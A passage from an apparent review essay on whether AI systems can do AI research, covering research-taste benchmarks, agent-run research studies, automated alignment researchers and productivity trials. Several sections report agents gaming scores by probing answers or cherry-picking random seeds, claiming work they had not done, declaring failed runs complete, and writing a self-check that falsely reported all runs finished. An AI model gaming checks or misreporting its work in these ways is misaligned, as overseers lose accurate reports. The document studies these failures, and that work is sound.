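The human experts were better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. A researcher with Fable's habits might adopt a change, such as sorting every training document by difficulty, because of one good run.

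The models did not invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature, and it found no genuinely new component in them or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. About a fifth tuned a known recipe, and nearly all the rest combined known methods. Forty hours on a small problem may not be enough for anyone to invent much, so these results are weak evidence that people are more original than the models.

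The models did much worse without a clear score. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version in which they didn't tell the model how they would score its result and gave it no data to check its progress against. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had worked with a score and might also have done worse without one. But most important research problems don't come with a score, so the second version is probably closer to what AI would face in a lab.

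A researcher who could predict results would need to run fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, relative to the usual change between experiments. Random variation makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two figures, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This improvement is slower than the recent growth in the compute multiplier, so better prediction probably explains only part of that growth. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human predictions for comparison.

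### Choosing what to work on

It is harder to test whether AI can choose a good research question, because it may take years to find out whether the question was worth asking. Most tests therefore compare AI's choices with experts' opinions or with what other researchers did next.

In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. A model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best result could be luck. Other leading models scored as low as 41%, and Fable 5 scored 48% at a low-effort setting.

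The experts often disagreed with each other too. At first, other researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred answers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the experts discussed their disagreements in pairs and Anthropic kept only the judgements they were confident about. Anthropic chose cases that people agree on because human judgement is the only available standard for research this hard to check. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model's choices match experts' clearest preferences, which may not be the same as whether it can predict which project would succeed.

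*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, using only literature from before 2026. The proposals covered many of the same problems and methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the real papers, especially on how likely they were to succeed. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper were rated lowest, which makes it less likely that the models had found good ideas that everyone else had missed. The comparison is demanding, though, because published papers have already been through a good deal of selection. Most human researchers' proposals might also be rated below them.

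Models may also share biases. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave models a research goal and the results so far, and had them choose what to do next. Some models consistently preferred different directions from those the human authors had proposed, often favouring scaling up or generalising the work. Several models shared some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra don't assume that the human authors were right, but if the shared preferences are mistakes, a lab could not correct them just by using several different models.

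AI looks much better in a test that Wenbo describes in *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. A Claude model saw the record of a research project and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which knew how the project had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. Claude Opus 4.7 won half of the comparisons and Claude Mythos won 60%. Wenbo concludes that human researchers' taste is no longer better than AI's. However, the record stopped just before the human took a detour, so the test compared AI with people only when they were about to go wrong. A fair comparison would also include cases where the human chose well.

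### Why the tests disagree

A model can do well on TasteVal and badly on TASTE because TasteVal uses measured results and TASTE uses expert opinions. A model that picks an unfashionable method that works would gain points on TasteVal and lose them on TASTE. A model that had learned to imitate experts might pick a popular idea that fails, which would have the opposite effect on its scores.

The tests also differ in how much feedback they give. On TasteVal, a bad first experiment may take up an hour, but the model can learn from it. On TASTE, the model gets one chance to judge a proposal and never sees a result. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguishes between judgement in easy-to-check and hard-to-check research, and thinks models would already be much stronger if training on one hard-to-check benchmark easily improved them on others.

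If experts' opinions are a poor standard, AI may already be better at choosing research projects than TASTE suggests. But if AI needs quick feedback to do well, it will remain weak at decisions whose results take a year to appear. Researchers could test which explanation is right by carrying out both proposals in a few dozen pairs, then checking whether the experts or the models more often picked the one that worked better. *TastyBench* takes an easier approach, using how quickly papers gather citations as a stand-in for success. But citations partly measure how fashionable a topic is, so this doesn't fully avoid the problem of a poor standard.

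### From small tests to the largest models

All of these experiments are tiny by the standards of a leading AI company. TasteVal uses one chip and usually scores a submission in less than ten minutes. The 1,000 GPU-hours that each agent had in RSI Arena equal six weeks on one chip, while the largest training runs use many thousands of chips for months. None of these studies tested whether the improvements would still help in a run of that size. Even an agent's best discovery could fail to help a large model, as happened with the document-sorting method that had helped a small one.

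Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by taking the best methods that agents and people found for the same small model, applying them to models 10 and 100 times larger, and comparing how well the gains lasted. If the agents' gains shrank faster as the models grew, that would suggest that the agents were fitting their methods too closely to the small model.

The tests also leave out much of a researcher's job. Someone else has already decided that the problem is worth solving, and the agent seldom has to coordinate with anyone. By Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 2.3 for choosing experiments would therefore speed up a whole lab by a factor of less than 2.3.

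But the tests may understate what AI could do with more resources. Opus 5.5's attempts on TasteVal cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53% more, although the efficiency gain was within the margin of error. A company could spend far more on a problem it cared about.

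| Stage of research | Best evidence | Standing relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training for one target | Rank and colleagues: 23.2% on average, against 51.1% for official models | Behind overall in March 2026, ahead on a few narrow targets |
| Post-training a general assistant | Huang and colleagues: 76% of the gap to Nvidia's version closed | Close to a professional product, with no human team on the same budget |
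| Speeding up small training runs | OpenAI's test, as thezvi describes it | Improving fast, with no direct human comparison |
| Designing experiments for a given problem | Jaffe and Sherburn: compute multiplier of 2.3 | Ahead of recruited experts when there is a clear score |
| Telling real effects from luck | Jaffe and Sherburn: review of transcripts | Behind the strongest experts |
| Turning a direction into a concrete plan | *IdeaTaste*: blind expert review | Behind published papers |
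| Judging research proposals | Anthropic's TASTE: 60%, against an estimated 77% | Behind experts and hard to tell from guessing |
| Setting a lab's research agenda | No controlled test | Unknown |

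## Experiments and demonstrations: whether AI can plan around its weaknesses

A researcher who is bad at statistics can still do good work by asking a statistician for help. An AI system with uneven abilities might get around its weak points in at least five ways:

- choose problems that a computer can check
- make many attempts and keep the best
- divide the work among several agents
- hand the weak step to a person or a tool
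- train a successor that lacks the weakness

All of these except making many attempts require knowing where the weakness is. Suppose an agent tends to mistake lucky results for real ones. If it doesn't know this, it has no reason to pick a problem with clearer results, have a second agent repeat its experiments, ask a person to review them, or write training examples that would make a new model more careful.

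If an agent makes many attempts instead, it needs a reliable way to recognise a good one. Suppose an agent solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and a test passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, so only about one in six passing answers is right. More attempts don't improve those odds. Researchers in Princeton University's *SAgE* group, which studies how to evaluate agents, analyse this limit in the paper *Inference Scaling fLaws*.

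Dividing work among agents helps most when they have different strengths. However, Anthropic found that while teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, those solutions were less aligned with what people would want.

People can also spot an AI's weakness and arrange the workaround themselves. The research may be just as good, but doing so takes up their time, so the lab speeds up less than it would with an AI that could plan around its own weaknesses.

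### What models know about their own abilities

An agent has to estimate its chance of success to decide whether to ask for help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared models' estimates with their actual results. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling these tasks apart, except within the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

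Later studies found the same overconfidence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose whether to solve or delegate each of 490 maths problems before starting it. The models kept more problems than they could solve, and some kept nearly all of them. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. They overestimated their success rates by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 38 (the small Qwen3.5-9B). The models lowered their estimates on a harder set of tasks, but not by enough.

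Models can still be overconfident after doing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated that it had succeeded on 77% of its tasks when it had succeeded on 22%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of agents, describes a study of ten models in which three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

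Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when an agent reasons well. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. Suppose it takes a person an hour to check an agent's work, and a failure that nobody catches wastes four hours. An agent that estimates its chance of failure at 23% will skip the check, because the expected loss is 0.92 hours, less than the hour the check takes. If its real chance of failure is 78%, skipping the check wastes 3.1 hours on average.

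A lab can correct for some of this overconfidence. If an agent estimates its chance of success at around 95% for tasks it usually solves and around 85% for tasks it usually fails, the staff can send everything below 90% to a person. This works as long as the estimates rank the tasks in roughly the right order. But then the staff are planning around the weakness, and it would be better if agents learned from their own records. When Barkan and colleagues showed models their earlier failures, some became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others did not change.

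### The shadow evaluations

Planning a whole research project is harder than predicting success on one task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using "shadow evaluations". An agent was given the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and the paper's authors graded its answer. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

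Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was about how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The authors wrote out these questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

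The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for AI usage fees, a separate GPU budget, its own computer and internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews of its drafts from an agent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

The human authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the prediction paper 1 out of 6. They criticized both for badly chosen data and experiments, little original contribution and almost unreadable writing. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the prediction paper, also objected to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.

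The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The human authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work straight away.

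### How the plans failed

Both agents settled on an approach too early. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare. A quick test of the first method gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The prediction agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, based on small or artificial datasets. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so they were left with their least interesting ones when they gave up on ideas too quickly.

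The agents also spent only about $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to figures in R&D World, though they could check their time and spending whenever they wanted and often did. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much an agent can do in an hour because they learned from the writing of people, who work far more slowly.

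The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. For example, it noted that the personality agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

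So an agent can have a correct description of the flaws in its work and still not change its plan. But the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues also had an AI try to plan around another AI's weaknesses. After pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the software and instructions that guided the agents. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems. The researchers had also tried their own workaround, telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient, but the agents still committed too early.

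### Small samples and newer models

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would recommend accepting a paper. If that was right, two papers would both be rejected about half the time.

The logs are stronger evidence, because the same mistakes recurred. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the prediction project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's agent software. This model also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. But it mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours it couldn't use.

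The study has other weaknesses. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Members of the core team acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents had to hand in a paper, so an agent with no positive result could not simply report that it had failed.

In reply to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, a reader argued that budgeting and knowing when to stop depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself. The GPT-5.6 run only partly addresses this objection, because the team spent less time adapting that software. A program that made the agent start again after three bad reviews might well have produced a better paper, but people would have made that plan for the agent.

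The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but does not appear to have published results yet. The closest evidence is an October 2026 test in other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each attempt 15 follow-up studies in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff at US national laboratories, proposed the studies and set the criteria for success. The agents were given these criteria and had no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the organisers restarted it and had it review its work, up to five times.

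None of the 135 papers met every condition. In 114 of them, the agent failed a check on the trustworthiness of its work, often because it had claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. However, the test was very strict, because a single missing record, such as a dated plan, was enough to fail a paper, and 128 papers had inadequate files or records.

Newer models did much better on the individual conditions. Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, met 60% of the conditions for each study, while Opus 5.5 met 80% and GPT-6 Astra met 84%. Astra passed the whole trustworthiness check on 11 of its 15 papers, and Opus 4.8 passed it on none. But Astra also judged all the papers, which may have raised its own score.

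Lee and colleagues then read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted its own work on too little evidence. In 34, it had noticed that it had missed a requirement and either carried on or listed the problem as a limitation. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned four experiments but left them off the list of runs to launch. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but the program used the same incomplete list and reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. Checking against the original plan would have caught the mistake. The 64 runs came from a set of 105 that probably left out Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may check their work better.

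### Search with a score

AI has had more success when people arranged the workaround for its weaknesses in advance. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose changes to a computer program. Another program runs and scores each version, and the best become starting points for further changes. Kirgis and colleagues list it among systems that have improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing.

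AlphaEvolve has a language model make many attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check. Bad proposals get low scores and drop out, so the model doesn't have to identify its own weaknesses. People choose the problem, design the search, decide what the score should include and write the program that computes it. If the score rewards speed but not accuracy, the search may find a fast program that gives wrong answers.

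Some systems apply this kind of search to the agent itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine has coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps new versions according to their scores on coding benchmarks. AIDE², from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions that guide an automated series of experiments. These systems come closer to an AI fixing its own weaknesses, but they can detect a weakness only if it lowers a score that people have chosen. Poor judgement about research questions, for example, may not affect a coding score.

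The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana, attempts a whole research project. The second version comes up with ideas, runs several branches of experiments and writes a paper. In 2025, three of its papers went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. The AI did the research, but people had designed the pipeline and arranged the reviews.

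Peer review is also a much less reliable check than an automatic score. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers will be accepted about half the time. The workshop result shows that the pipeline can sometimes write a paper good enough for a workshop, but it provides little evidence of how often it can do so or how well the system plans.

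### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a clearer success. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People would face a similar problem when supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% after that training, a method that gets it to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison exaggerates the agents'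 advantage, because they were free to invent methods while the two people only tuned existing ones, but the agents still closed nearly all of the gap.

The researchers had already done much of the planning for the agents. They chose the problem, the measure of success, the models and the data, and built a forum where the agents could share results. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to start from, to correct a weakness they had noticed in how groups of agents explore. Without these directions, the agents soon crowded into a few kinds of method, made slower progress and ended with a lower score.

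People supplied the measure of success, without which the agents would have had nothing to improve. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, understates this contribution when it describes proposing directions as the only meaningful human role in this research. Wen and colleagues expect designing measures of success to become the main bottleneck in this kind of research.

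The agents did plan well within these limits. In early trials, they did better when they chose their own order of work than when they had to follow a fixed sequence. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they ran a small experiment before committing to full training. The agents in the shadow evaluations also ran small tests early, but they often drew the wrong conclusions from them. Wen's agents could check their guesses against a trustworthy score, so a bad guess did little harm. This fits the finding from TasteVal that models choose experiments much better when they have a clear score.

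The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out which answers were correct. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the discovered methods on new kinds of data. One worked on both maths and coding problems, and the other only on maths. When they tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

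### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went further in testing whether agents need human guidance. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get around safety training. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

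The researchers took several precautions to make the score hard to game. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was their geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero. They hid another benchmark from the agents. Separate AI monitors read the code before each run and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. These precautions seem to have mattered, because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over to other tests.

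The best method for each of the ten behaviours also reduced that behaviour on the hidden benchmark and continued to work on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Later checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The side effects are less clear, though the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's safeguard was set to reject only larger drops.

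Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. It still shows that making many cheap attempts is useful when the scoring is good. An agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, compared with $150 for a researcher.

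Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a person's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help, although different starting directions had helped in April. This may be because the later agents were more capable, or because they began with a shared survey of earlier research that gave them enough directions. In one test, the agents' score fell from 29% to 21% without the survey, but the researchers ran each version only once.

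For problems like these, AI seems to need people more to decide what counts as success than to supply ideas. That is still a large gap, because a lab that wanted its agents to improve their own research judgement would first need a good way to measure it, and benchmarks such as TASTE rely on experts who often disagree.

### Training a successor

The last workaround is to train a new model that lacks the weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Chen and colleagues tested a case closer to what a lab would need, in which a model improves a slightly stronger one. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Sonnet scored 156 and the early Opus scored 158.

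Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, gave the early model an alignment score of 65%. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%.

This result is promising because it suggests that a model can quickly fix known faults in a successor more capable than itself. But the 65% score comes from the same kind of automated audit that guided Sonnet's search, so it may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. People had also named the ten faults and set up the audit. Chen and colleagues warn that the method can't address faults that are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. Poor planning in a six-day research project would appear only after days of work, and they expect slower progress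 on faults of that kind because each attempt to fix one would take a long and expensive run.

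## Trials and reports: how much more individual researchers get done

Agents worked alone in most of these experiments, but at AI companies people give them tasks, catch their mistakes and take over when they get stuck. An AI with uneven abilities could save such a team a lot of time, or waste the team's time by producing work that someone has to redo. The most reliable way to find out which happens is a randomised trial, where it is determined at random when people may use AI.

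### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

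The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

The slowdown may have been specific to this setting. The programmers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations, found evidence for five, and warned against applying the result to other work or later models.

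The programmers may keep misjudging how AI affects their speed even after it stops slowing them down. Just after doing the work, they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. Their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure.

### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning programmers' time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the new programmers' time by an estimated 4%, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

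METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

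This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI makes five of them ten times faster but doesn't help with the rest. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 55, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI can't help with, the trial will show no speed-up.

The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

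Task times have also become harder to measure. Some programmers in the second trial worked on one task while an agent ran on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

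METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that newer models probably make programmers materially faster. Neither trial included people at leading AI companies, who also design experiments and wait for training runs.

### Time saved and code accepted

If people won't work without AI, researchers can estimate how long the work they do with it would have taken by hand. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge read a summary of each record and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR compared this estimate with the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

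Each person's estimated time savings fell between about 1.5-fold and 13-fold. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits. It checked the judge against only 34 human estimates, and the judge usually gave longer times than people did. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and every estimate was lower than the judge's. The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

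Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate how much more people achieve. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speed-up of 2.5. But that figure is right only if the 12 extra hours' worth of code is as valuable, hour for hour, as the first four. If the researcher needed only four hours' worth of code, the day's work would take five hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.6.

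Much of the extra work may have little value. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for time-consuming extras, such as nice-to-have tools, that people wouldn't have made by hand. In a small sample of one staff member's work, tasks the person wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time needed to do the whole sample by hand.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. In a separate study in March, METR (2026) looked at solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Four maintainers of the software projects involved reviewed 296 AI-written changes, The Decoder reports. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program, according to a summary on daily.dev.

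Rejected changes can use up most of the time that AI saves. If a task takes two hours by hand and checking an agent's version takes 20 minutes, an agent that always succeeds makes the work six times faster. If half of its changes fail and a person has to redo those by hand, the average task takes 80 minutes and the work is only 1.5 times faster.

However, the agents in the study came from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments. If an agent could fix every rejected change, and a person needed only another 20 minutes to check each fix, the speed-up would be fourfold. An agent that often makes mistakes can still save a lot of time if it can correct them when someone points them out.

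### What Anthropic reports

AI companies have more recent figures about the people who actually build leading models, but these figures don't come from randomised trials.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much finished code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The essay gives that period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but output per engineer hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

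Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May, but that share doesn't measure how much time people saved, because they still have to explain what they want and review the result. Anthropic has found that human review is now a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

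Some of the extra code does seem valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. No one would have spent that long on it, so the company gained a more reliable system for much less effort, rather than saving four years of work.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI had increased their output. The median answer was about fourfold, compared with working on the same projects without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. If the staff overestimated as much as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true gain would be about 2.7-fold, though their errors could easily be larger or smaller.

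Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The median respondent also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The two studies involved different people doing different work, but the contrast is another reason to distrust self-reports.

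### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works without human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

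Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 1% for March, which fits this trend. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that more than 90% of the work, including the 26% that Claude led, was at level 3 or above. None of the work was at level 5.

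The growth is striking, but we can't calculate a speed-up from it alone. Suppose AI leads work that used to take 26% of a researcher's time and makes it ten times faster, collaborates on work that took 65%, and doesn't help with the other 9%. If collaboration halves the time that work takes, the researcher's overall speed-up is about 2.3. If it saves only a tenth of the time, the speed-up is about 1.4. The result therefore depends more on how much time collaboration saves than on the 26% that made the headlines.

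The index is also a prototype, which Anthropic based on Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. If the records describe today's mix of tasks, the share of work that AI leads could rise without saving anyone time, because some of that work is work people would never have done by hand.

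People still seem to be better at choosing research directions. In the test that Wenbo described, Claude often suggested a better next step when a researcher was about to go wrong. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Staff can still benefit from a model like this if they know when they need advice.

### What OpenAI reports

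OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employed, because an agent might do a day of human work in an hour or spend all day on a bad approach. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

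OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and says it has now reached that goal. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. High-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's coding agents write.

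Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular technical help sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. Researchers apparently now get this help from agents, which saves time for them and for the colleagues who used to answer their questions.

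### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code probably means that its researchers get more than twice as much done. He divides their work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If the amount of code rises M-fold and the amount of other work stays the same, research output rises M^β-fold. Kwa assumes that β is a half, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83.

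This version assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between code and other work. For other values, Kwa uses the formula that extends Amdahl's law to tasks that can partly replace each other. If AI makes coding g times faster per hour, the researcher speed-up U is

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Anthropic reported the amount of code rather than the coding speed. The amount depends on both the speed and how much time researchers choose to spend coding. If they divide their time in the most productive way,

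M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

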